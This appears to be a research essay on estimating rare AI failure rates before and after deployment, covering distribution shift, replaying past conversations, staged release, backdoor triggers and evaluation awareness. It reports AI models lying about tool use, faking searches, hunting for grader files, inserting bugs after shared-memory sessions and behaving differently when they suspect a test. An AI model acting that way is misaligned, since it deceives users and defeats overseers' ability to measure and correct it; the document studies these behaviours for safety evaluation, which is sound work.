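Suppose the set contains every distribution in which no test input becomes more than M times as common. The worst of these distributions concentrates all use on the riskiest 1/M of test inputs. With M = 10, the evaluator would report the average failure probability over the riskiest tenth. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) shows more generally that protecting a model against such shifts is equivalent to controlling its performance on its worst inputs.

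How much the failure rate changes depends on how failures are spread across inputs. The two models described earlier both have an r(P) of 1 in 10,000, but one is equally likely to fail on every input and the other is certain to fail on a few. With M = 10, the bound M·r(P) is 1 in 1,000 for both. Under the worst such shift, the first model's rate stays at 1 in 10,000, while the second's rises to the bound. Information about f(x) on individual inputs can therefore support a much tighter bound than the average alone.

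This method assumes that the true Q is in the chosen set, which usually rules out untested inputs. It also requires enough failures in the test results to identify the riskiest inputs. If the tests found no failures, every reweighting gives a failure rate of zero. The evaluator must then multiply an upper confidence limit, such as 3/n, by M, which again gives the bound for the worst possible spread of failures.

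### Conformal prediction under covariate shift

Conformal prediction uses past errors to attach a guarantee to a new prediction. The analyst gives each of n calibration examples a score for how far off the model was and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a 90% guarantee, the threshold is the score at rank 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. If the new example comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the threshold. This threshold can set the width of an interval around a numerical prediction or determine when a language model should decline to answer.

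The guarantee can fail when the inputs change. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) restored it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* by weighting each calibration score by w(x). They tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits of the data and artificially shifted test inputs. Intervals with a 90% target contained the true value 82.2% of the time without weights, 90.8% with the correct weights, and 91.0% with weights estimated by a classifier.

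Their theorem assumes that the analyst knows the frequency ratio, that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, and that every input that can occur in deployment can also occur in testing. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) notes that standard covariate shift also requires Q to be fixed in advance. If deployment inputs depend on data already collected, the method needs different weights. People create this dependence when they study a model's past failures to find new ones.

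A guarantee of at most one failure in a million predictions needs at least 999,999 calibration examples, even if the inputs don't change. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the prediction includes every possible answer. If the inputs do change, the same happens when a new input's weight is too large a share of the total. It is at least clear from such a prediction that there is too little evidence, which may not be clear from an importance-weighted estimate.

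Experiments with language models show how much these methods depend on their assumptions, even at error rates of several percent. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used one prompt template to set a threshold for when a model should answer a question, with a risk limit of 10%. With a template that asked for explicit reasoning, the risk rose to 20.3%. Recalibrating on examples with the new template lowered it to 6.7%.

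Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, consider an operator who wants to guarantee that a system will answer at least a set share of questions and get no more than a set share of those answers wrong. If the operator knows only a cap on the frequency ratio, no procedure can work for every distribution within the cap, however many samples it uses. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method issued a guarantee in 583 when it had the exact weights and in 8 when it had to estimate them. None of those guarantees failed. In a test with real data, where the questions changed from one reading-comprehension set to another about news articles, the method issued no guarantee.

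### Why a traffic sample can miss the change

A change in inputs can be large enough to matter for rare failures but too small to detect by comparing a sample of current traffic with the test inputs. An auditor who intervenes only when this comparison shows a difference could therefore miss it.

Suppose inputs with a certain trigger always make the model fail, and their share of traffic rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000. At a billion inputs a day, these failures rise from 1,000 to 10,000 a day. Even at the higher rate, a random sample of 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing no trigger.

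With n independent inputs, any test's chance of raising a correct alarm can exceed its chance of raising a false one by at most n · TV(P, Q), where TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance between the two input distributions. That distance is 9 in a million here, so with 10,000 inputs the difference is at most 9 percentage points. If the auditor accepts false alarms 5% of the time, the test will detect the change at most 14% of the time, even if the auditor knows exactly what the trigger is.

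A larger change can also go unnoticed if the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In the 0.01-nat example, a sample of 1,000 inputs would contain 1.6 failing inputs on average. These might look like any other odd requests unless someone graded the model's responses. But the auditor could easily detect a large, harmless change, such as more questions about holiday travel in December.

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore recommend monitoring failures instead of inputs. Their method computes an upper confidence limit on the failure rate before deployment and keeps updating a lower limit on the rate in use. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a chosen tolerance. The analyst can check the results continuously without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm, and the inputs may keep changing in any way. However, someone must check at least some of the responses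 for failures. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also shows, for a related method, that the expected delay grows as the increase in the failure rate gets smaller. An increase from 1 to 10 in a million is very small in absolute terms, even though it is tenfold.

### Are real changes related to failure?

One objection to these bounds is that they describe worst cases. If every deployment input could have come up in testing,

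r(Q) = r(P) + Cov(w, f)

where the covariance, taken over test inputs, measures whether the inputs that become more common are also the ones that fail more often. If the two are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the failure rate stays the same, however large M or the divergence may be. Traffic might double in one language and halve in another without affecting a failure that depends on something else.

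Worst cases can also be unrealistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which searching for the worst fifth of cases produces a hospital that always orders a laboratory test for healthy patients and never for sick ones. The paper instead limits the search to specific, understandable changes, such as in how often doctors order the test. This gives more realistic bounds, but only if the evaluator has thought of the right changes.

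*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) provides evidence from social science that real changes are often milder than worst-case ones. The paper analyses 680 studies from two projects in which laboratories at 65 sites repeated the same experiments. Differences in participants' age, education and other recorded characteristics did not fully explain the differences between sites. But on a suitable scale, the remaining differences were often no larger than the recorded ones. Prediction intervals based on this pattern were reliable and much shorter than worst-case intervals. The laboratories were trying to reproduce the same conditions, and Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to settings like this, without adversaries or deliberate changes in recruitment. People who write jailbreaks are adversaries, and they deliberately make the covariance positive.

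The best evidence of how a language model's failure rate responds to changing inputs would be a record of earlier changes in use, with failure rates forecast beforehand and checked afterwards. Williams and colleagues found that replacing current conversations with older ones changed estimated misbehaviour rates by at most a factor of about 2.5, which suggests a modest covariance for those behaviours over that period. But they warn against treating this as evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what models can do, such as new tools. The roughly 1.3 million conversations they analysed in total are also too few to measure how a one-in-a-million failure responds to a change in traffic.

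Evidence about what triggers a failure could help where counting failures cannot, because researchers could check whether the trigger was becoming more common or test it directly. Without such evidence, a developer has to rely on future changes resembling past ones, and there are few past changes to learn from. Even if ten changes had passed without a serious increase in failures, and the next were a random draw from the same population, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of causing one would be 26%.

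## Can recorded or live traffic stand in for future use?

Between August 2025 and March 2026, the rate at which ChatGPT's reasoning models produced hateful content rose, fell and rose again. Williams and colleagues counted about 11 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5, 38 from GPT-5.1, 18 from GPT-5.2 and 39 from GPT-5.4. Each model answered different conversations, so the differences between the figures reflect changes in both the models and how people used them. A developer has to estimate both to predict the next model's rate.

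### Users, tasks, tools and scaffolds

Use can change in several ways at once. New users may write in another language or work in a different profession, and existing users may bring longer tasks. A new tool, such as a connection to someone's email, creates inputs that no earlier model received. A rewritten system prompt alters every input, even if users type the same things as before.

Traffic figures rarely separate changes in what users ask from changes the developer makes to the system. For the median category of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the largest changes came between models. Some of the variation within a deployment probably came from what users were asking. But OpenAI also updated its system prompts and made other adjustments during those periods, so the figures don't show how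 much of the variation came from users.

The effect of the scaffold is easier to isolate, because a researcher can change it and keep everything else the same. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical medical services built on one model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction to the model and returns its first answer. In the second, the scaffold makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of the model alone would give the same result for both services.

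The team also ran an experiment with three leading models and four scaffolds, ranging from a plain chatbot to a prompt that explicitly asks the model to help users check its answers. Coders scored how well the model supported checking in each of 180 transcripts, without knowing which scaffold had been used. The explicit prompt raised one model to the maximum score and had no measurable effect on another. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold will affect one model the way it affected another. The experiment provides little evidence about the size of such effects on rare failures, since it scored a form of helpfulness and averaged only 15 transcripts per pairing of model and scaffold.

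### More capable models get harder work

A model's abilities also affect its inputs, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and check its work less often. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model so far, but rated its overall risk higher than that of previous models. It reported that people used the model more autonomously than any earlier model, and that the model's skill in software engineering and cybersecurity made it better at working around restrictions. Anthropic also considers serious harm more likely when models carry out large technical jobs with little oversight than when people review and revise the models' work.

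Suppose, with invented figures, that an old model fails on one in a million easy tasks and one in a thousand hard tasks, and that 1% of its tasks are hard. Its failure rate is about 11 in a million. A new model fails half as often on both kinds of task, but users give it more hard tasks because it is better at them, so they make up 10% of its work. Its failure rate is about 50 in a million, more than four times the old model's. A developer who tested the new model on the old mix of tasks would have predicted about 5.5 in a million.

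The forecast in this example is wrong by a factor of nine and in the wrong direction. The error may also take time to appear, because in the first days after a release people may still send the new model the kind of work they sent the old one, and only later discover what else it can do. The failure rate also doesn't measure the damage from each failure, which is likely to grow as people give the model more permissions and review less of its output.

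### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published in December, lists "deployment simulation" alongside the monitoring of training and of internal use. The method replays recorded conversations with a model that the company has not yet released. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, the developer keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes everything after it.
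2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the developer's list.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the instructions for the model that will grade the replies, and counts the failures. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader examines real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the result with the forecast.

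The forecast is the new model's failure rate on the old model's inputs, so it doesn't account for changes in the inputs. Replayed conversations do look more genuine than invented tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

Replay also cuts each conversation off after one reply. Everything before that reply, including the earlier answers, comes from a conversation with the old model. If the new model tends to make a small mistake early and then build on it, replay may never show the later stages. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues did not find that simulating several turns meaningfully improved their estimates, but a grader can recognise their categories in a single reply.

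### Forecasts and outcomes

The most demanding test of replay so far was on GPT-5.4. The team replayed conversations from GPT-5.2, forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the forecasts with a sample of about 700,000 real conversations from March 2026. The table shows the rates for eight of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Observed, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Observed, GPT-5.4 |
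|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. It was badly wrong about calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and then behaves as if it had run a search. Replay predicted a sharp fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the predicted level. Forecasts were off by more than a factor of two in five of the 20 categories, and all five were too low. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a developer deciding whether to release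 a model.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across its forecasts for GPT-5.4 and retrospective forecasts for earlier models. Across 60 pairs of category and model, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast would show some correlation, because a few kinds of misbehaviour are consistently hundreds of times as common as others from one model to the next.

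A better test is whether replay predicts the new rate more accurately than assuming that the old rate will continue. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score over all categories was no better. OpenAI emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where replay was closer in 8. But this comparison favours replay, because it includes only categories where the old rate was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

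The team registered one set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and a second set on April 20, after improving the simulation but before looking at the outcomes. The published forecasts are the second set. They could not have been fitted to the results, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model. The March forecasts did not beat the old rates on average either.

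Replay did much better than OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which are real user prompts that had previously led to misbehaviour. Replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, while the challenging prompts did so in 7. Both methods use real traffic, so the difference suggests that selecting prompts at random matters more than taking them from real users. Selection also changes what public benchmarks measure. Arena-Hard consists of prompts filtered from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models. Vishwarupe and colleagues looked for eight aspects of interaction and found that Chatbot Arena touches on four and Arena-Hard on one.

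### Why some forecasts were wrong

To separate the sources of error, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, apart from sampling noise, but most of the largest errors appeared even in this test. The team suspects the main cause was running the model through different software from that used to serve users, which it has since fixed. Switching to GPT-5.2's conversations changed the results much less. Over roughly three months, changes in chat traffic therefore mattered less than imperfections in the simulation. The two kinds of error can also partly cancel, so a forecast may look accurate even when both are large.

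The team sampled conversations from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but its later analysis suggested that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. This creates a conflict for rare failures, since a short period yields fewer conversations and a long one includes older patterns of use.

OpenAI says that replay, as tested, can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour is harder than counting a known one. The audit of GPT-5.4's real traffic found nothing new, as the team had predicted. At the preregistered threshold of about 0.003%, 700,000 conversations would contain 20 cases on average, and the team assumed that its auditor would always notice a behaviour that appeared at least ten times. There is little evidence for this assumption. When the team simulated the release of GPT-5.1 in retrospect,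 the auditor found calculator hacking, but that was a single, relatively common behaviour.

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more of the conversations likely to produce failures and then correct for the imbalance. This is importance weighting again, and it requires some idea of which conversations are likely to produce them. They add that even this would not be enough to find failures that arise from new capabilities and that old conversations don't trigger.

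### Privacy and outside evaluators

Developers can replay only conversations they have permission to use. The OpenAI team used ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, the coding agent Codex, and traffic from other companies' applications. For technical reasons, it also excluded conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover only the remaining traffic. These exclusions matter little if the excluded conversations resemble the included ones, but some people may choose a temporary chat because a subject is sensitive. Any kind of input that occurs only in the excluded traffic remains untested.

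Before the replay, software removed information that could identify users. This protects users but also changes the input. For example, if a model behaved differently after seeing a particular employer's name, replaying the conversation without that name could hide the failure.

Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out that governments, safety organisations and independent researchers also need to evaluate models under realistic conditions. The OpenAI researchers tried a public substitute called WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5-series models.

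Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The loss of accuracy from using WildChat is surprisingly small given how much chatbots changed between 2023 and 2026, which suggests that the rates of fairly common chat failures don't depend strongly on the details of use. The comparison covered only chat, so it is much weaker evidence about agents. Outsiders also normally can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders used to detect misalignment. Without that reasoning, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant.

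### Simulating an agent's tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next input depends on what its last action did. One task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and other systems. The developer usually can't restore all of these to their earlier state, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage the forecast is supposed to prevent.

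Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of Codex tasks by OpenAI employees, all from tasks for which they had the complete code. The simulator had access to the original record, a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of earlier tool calls and responses, and read-only versions of network services. A third model was given a real and a simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

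When the team replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the model misbehaved at rates close to those in real use. The team forecast that GPT-5.4's successor, GPT-5.5, would misbehave more in most categories.

To find rare failures, the simulator has to produce the unusual tool responses that would set them off, such as a service that suddenly stops working or an error message that reveals a password. Responses that are realistic on average are not enough. The original record helps because it contains the breakdowns that happened, and the team notes that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. But the record becomes less useful when the new model takes a substantially different path from the old one, as a more capable model is likely to do often. The simulator then has to guess what the tools would have returned.

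### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can avoid some of these guesses by releasing the model to a few people first and watching what happens. Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview inside the company before giving any customers access. Each stage of the release provides new inputs and new failure counts.

Live counts can correct a bad forecast quickly if the failure is fairly common. Suppose OpenAI had graded the first 10,000 replies from GPT-5.4 for calculator hacking. If the forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 had been right, the chance of seeing three or more cases would have been less than 0.1%. At the rate the team later observed, the chance would have been about 68%.

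A standard Bayesian way to combine the two sources is to treat the forecast r₀ as if it came from m graded replies. After k failures in n live replies, the updated rate is

(m · r₀ + k) / (m + n)

With four cases in 10,000 live replies and a forecast that counts as 100,000 replies (m = 100,000), the updated rate for calculator hacking is 5.2 per 100,000. If the forecast counts as only 10,000 replies, the updated rate is 20.9 per 100,000, much nearer to the observed 35.2. The developer should base m on how accurate earlier forecasts were, and use a small m for a method that has once been wrong by a factor of 21. If the live count would have been almost impossible under the forecast, it makes more sense to find out what went wrong than to average the forecast with the live data.

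When failures are too rare to appear in the early stages, the number that could occur in the next stage depends on how much larger that stage is. After a stage without failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate. Within that limit, the next stage could have an average of up to 30 failures if it has ten times as many uses, or up to six if it has twice as many. Smaller steps reduce the possible harm at each stage, but they delay the full release, and they help only if someone notices the failures.

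The rule also assumes that the next group of users resembles the last. Anthropic's employees used Mythos Preview for research and development, model training and security work, so even a long record without failures among them would be little evidence of how often the model would fail with, for example, distressed teenagers seeking advice. The developer can make the first groups more varied, or calculate separate failure rates for different kinds of task and weight them by each kind's expected share of use.

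Early use can also reveal failures that nobody had forecast. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, the company observed new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. Because these changes altered the system, failure counts from before the pause no longer described it.

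Live use can show that the failure rate measured in tests was too high as well as too low. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use, apparently because of how they interpreted the purpose of the tests. OpenAI is starting to track this gap directly.

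### When an old rate expires

Several kinds of change should lead a developer to stop relying on an old failure rate, but the developer can often reuse much of the evidence behind it.

| Change | Problem with the old rate | What the developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | f(x) may differ on any input | Old conversations, replayed with the new model |
| New system prompt, memory or other scaffold | Nearly every input is different | Old user messages, placed in the new scaffold |
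| New tool or permission | Some inputs could not have occurred before | Old tasks that don't need the tool, after a fresh check |
| New group of users | Input frequencies change | Separate rates for each kind of task, combined in new proportions |
| Major news event or new season | Input frequencies change, perhaps briefly | Traffic from recent weeks or a similar earlier period |
| New grader or definition of failure | The count can change when behaviour doesn't | Stored replies, graded again |

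The problem in the last row also arises in practice. Williams and colleagues had to recalculate the GPT-5 results on the challenging prompts because OpenAI had changed its graders since publishing the original results. Changes to privacy rules can cause a similar problem by changing which conversations a developer may sample, even if people use the model in the same way.

An old failure rate can still be partly informative. Anthropic argues that its earlier models were too poor at concealment to hide dangerous, consistent goals across heavy use, so the lack of warning signs suggests that its training process tends not to produce such goals. It gave this record less weight for Mythos Preview than before because the jump in capability from the previous model was larger than those between earlier releases. The document doesn't give a figure for this discount, and there is no established formula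 for calculating one. A developer could estimate it by checking how well each past model's failure rates predicted the next model's, but the published comparisons cover only a few releases and mostly small changes in use.

Measured rates also go out of date without any announced change, as the variation within single deployments suggests, so a developer needs to keep measuring. For the rarest failures, the developer may not be able to measure fast enough. Showing that a failure occurs in at most one in 10 million replies takes about 30 million graded replies without a failure, or 30 weeks of grading at a million replies a week. The samples of ChatGPT traffic from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 begin in August, November, December and March, so at that pace a new model would arrive before the developer finished measuring the old one.

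## Which inputs cannot be sampled before release?

Some inputs will be missing from the tests no matter how long a developer keeps testing. A model in use may read an email about next year's election, call a program that nobody has written yet, or place an order that spends a real customer's money. Testers can't sample genuine examples of these inputs before release, because each contains a deployment-only feature, one that occurs only in real use. These inputs count toward e, the untested share of deployment inputs in the earlier bound on the failure rate.

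Almost every long input is new in the sense that nobody has sent exactly those words before, but most of this novelty is harmless. A feature that appears in deployment but not in testing matters only if the failure probability f(x) depends on it. What testers can do about such a feature depends on why it is missing from their tests.

### Events and tools that do not exist yet

The simplest example is the date. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a forum post about finding inputs on which a model behaves unacceptably, points out that a model trained on web text could use the date to tell training from deployment. A tester can type a later date into a prompt, but it is much harder to supply everything else that would be true on that date, such as the news, the version numbers of common programs and the names of newer AI models. Another post, *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*,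 argues that the real world will always contain things testers could not have predicted, and that any of them could reveal to a model that it has been deployed.

Its author also fears that training against known failures could make matters worse. When developers penalise the failures they find, a model might learn to behave well everywhere, or only in situations that developers can test. Either way, the failures would disappear from the tests. The author concludes that trying out inputs without looking inside the model is close to hopeless. That seems too strong for ordinary failures. If a model mishandles a new file format by accident, tests on other unfamiliar formats give some idea of how often this happens. The argument is strongest when a model is already trying to hide something, or when training happens to favour behaving well only in situations that developers can test.

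Testers also can't compile a complete list of triggers from the training data. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, researchers trained models on triggers that each stood for a president, then tested the models on triggers and presidents left out of training. In some runs, accuracy on the new triggers rose from 83%, the chance level, to 100% during the second pass through the data. In other runs it stayed near chance. The training loss, the error measure that developers watch during training, fell just as smoothly in both groups, so developers couldn't use it to tell which models had learned to respond to the new triggers.

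Once a new tool exists or an event has happened, the developer can test inputs that contain it, which limits the exposure to the time before those tests. Suppose such a feature appears in 1 in 100,000 of a billion daily inputs and always causes a failure. A developer who tests it after a day will have allowed 10,000 failures, and one who tests it after a month will have allowed 300,000. Fast retesting is therefore valuable when each failure does little damage. It does not protect against a failure that would be catastrophic the first time, and someone has to guess which new things are worth testing.

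### Inputs that are hard to compute

A comment on *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* quotes alignment researcher Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves badly only when its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number published as a factoring challenge. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, but nobody could find the pair when Christiano wrote, so even a tester who understood the model perfectly could not write the input that triggers the bad behavior. If someone later published the factors, the model could encounter them after release.

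Christiano calls the example silly, but it shows that testers can know a trigger without being able to test it. The same problem arises whenever a condition is easier to check than to satisfy. For example, an agent can run a short program to check a bank's digital signature on a message, but only the bank can produce that signature. Testers could get a sample by asking the bank, though this is inconvenient. Other conditions are harder because nobody knows how to satisfy them even in principle. A commenter suggests a text whose SHA-512 hash, a kind of numerical fingerprint, is all zeros. Computer scientists strongly suspect that such a text exists but haven't proved it, so a tester who found this rule in a model couldn't show that the failure was possible.

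Christiano's way around the problem is to replace the input with a description of it, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* calls this a pseudo-input and weights each one by how likely it is to come up. Its contribution to the failure rate is

P(an input in use fits the description) × P(the model fails, given such an input)

If one input in ten million will contain the factors and the model always fails on them, these inputs add one in ten million to the overall failure probability. Testers can't find the frequency of these inputs or the model's failure rate on them by counting. They have to forecast the frequency and estimate the failure rate from evidence about how the model works, since nobody can run it on a genuine example. Christiano also rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill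 everyone", because no model could be safe on inputs defined that way.

A model that deliberately waited for a rare signal would have to recognise good opportunities and hold back until one came. Anthropic tested this by telling Claude Mythos Preview to attempt a hidden side task only when confident of succeeding unnoticed. With the most effective instruction, the model attempted only one task in the first set and succeeded unnoticed about 35% of the time. On a second set, the same instruction lowered its success rate. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the model can't reliably judge such opportunities. But a trigger that arises by accident in training requires no judgement or planning, so we can infer little about such triggers from these results.

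### Long histories and real consequences

The model organism described earlier, which put bugs into code only after several sessions had shared a memory file, was part of a test of Anthropic's own auditing, and the audit did not detect it. Anthropic considers the triggering conditions plausible in real use, but they did not occur in the audit or in its employees' use of its models at the time. A real model with the same disposition would therefore have done no harm in that internal use until something, such as a new tool or scaffold, changed the inputs. Anthropic's monitoring system did detect the behaviour when it occurred, so monitoring would help after such a change but not before it.

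Auditors could in principle have sampled this trigger by running several linked sessions. Long histories are hard to cover because there are so many of them. If an assistant has ten kinds of session, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five, and testing each one takes five sessions. Testers can save time by writing the memory file themselves, but their notes may differ from those the model would have written. Anthropic's newer audits can start from its employees' actual sessions and use copies of its real code. The company hasn't measured how much realism this adds.

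Real consequences are harder to supply, because a tester can't let a model delete a hospital's records to find out whether it would. One compromise is to use real but small stakes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which the company's model, Beam, runs a vending business in the cafeteria of its New York office. Beam sets the prices, finds suppliers and arranges deliveries. Andon Labs, which set up the trial, caps Beam's spending, and a person must approve bank transfers. Because these controls can stop an action, Reflection AI counts what Beam attempts as well as what it completes.

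The money and customers are real, so Beam would be wrong to dismiss the business as a simulation. But a snack budget offers much less temptation than access to a company's servers, and one business provides one long history rather than thousands of independent tests. Andon Labs plans to turn selected moments from the trial into scenarios that it can replay many times, though the replays won't have real consequences.

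### Evaluation awareness as an input feature

A model's behavior may also depend on whether an input seems like a test overall, in which case the features that create this impression act together as a trigger. Suppose a model fails on one in 1,000 inputs that it classifies as real use, and never on others. If it classified 94.6% of production conversations but at most 1.1% of traditional tests as real use, as in the comparison by Williams and colleagues, its failure rate would be about 95 in 100,000 in production and at most 1.1 in 100,000 in testing.

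In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could make this distinction when asked. They used 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, covering both chat and agents' coding work. After reading a transcript, the model answered up to five questions about where it came from. The researchers chose each model's questions separately from a pool of 20, because questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked badly for another. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

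The researchers report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family had the highest AUROC in that family.

| Developer | AUROC, from oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
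| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

The examples of real use came from public collections, so they may not resemble any company's actual traffic. The scores also depended on which model had written the replies. Every judge rated conversations with Claude models as more like real use, although all the conversations compared were real. This difference remained when the team replaced up to the last nine messages with new ones. A replayed conversation may therefore keep traces of the model that first held it. This is a smaller problem for developers who replay conversations from their own earlier models.

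Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably reveals more awareness than it would show unprompted, so Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. They assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. Counting how often a model mentions being tested gives a lower bound, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Suspicious tasks and suspicious surroundings

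A model might suspect a test because the task is unusual or because the surroundings seem fake. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separated these two causes. They summarised tasks from records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and gave those tasks to models in a simulated version of Claude Code. The simulation was built on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the users and tools that another model encounters.

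Models then picked which of two transcripts was more likely to be a test. On ordinary tasks, the best model, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time and most did worse than guessing, so the simulated surroundings were fairly convincing. But when the simulated task offered a chance to sabotage safety research, every model tested this way rated the session as more test-like than the real ones.

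Souly and colleagues think this second kind of suspicion may be unavoidable, because models probably don't yet do much work with such high stakes. They argue that the suspicion is harmless if the same tasks would also cause it in real use, since the test would still represent what the model does there. That seems right if the model can judge only from the task itself, but in a real case it might look further and find evidence that no test contained.

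The team found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models it studied, but the models' outputs often mentioned that they might be in a test. With reasoning turned on, this happened in 17.1% of cases for the Opus 4.5 preview and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, or after some other trigger.

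A similar comparison for Beam found less cause for concern. Reflection AI had another model search Beam's reasoning and answers for statements that Beam was being tested. Such statements were about as common on most of the company's safety tests as on prompts from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The exception was the jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes said that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Reflection AI thinks this may help the model resist, and a real jailbreak would presumably prompt the same remark. The company also cautions that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. In a separate biology test, Beam searched its computer for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers, so a simulation may have to withstand inspection to be convincing.

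### Telling a model that it is deployed

Telling a model that it is in real use does not always stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026), models classified between 15% and 55% of the interactions as evaluations even when the system prompt stated that they were deployed. Text written in the style of an AI researcher, with technical terms and citations, raised the share by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with plainer text. For three models, versions that reason before answering also suspected a test more often than versions that don't, by about 9 to 31 points.

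The models that suspected they were being tested were right. The statement in the system prompt imitated deployment poorly, and the models gave considerable weight to other clues. An experiment that compares "test" and "deployment" prompts may therefore compare two conditions that a model partly recognises as tests.

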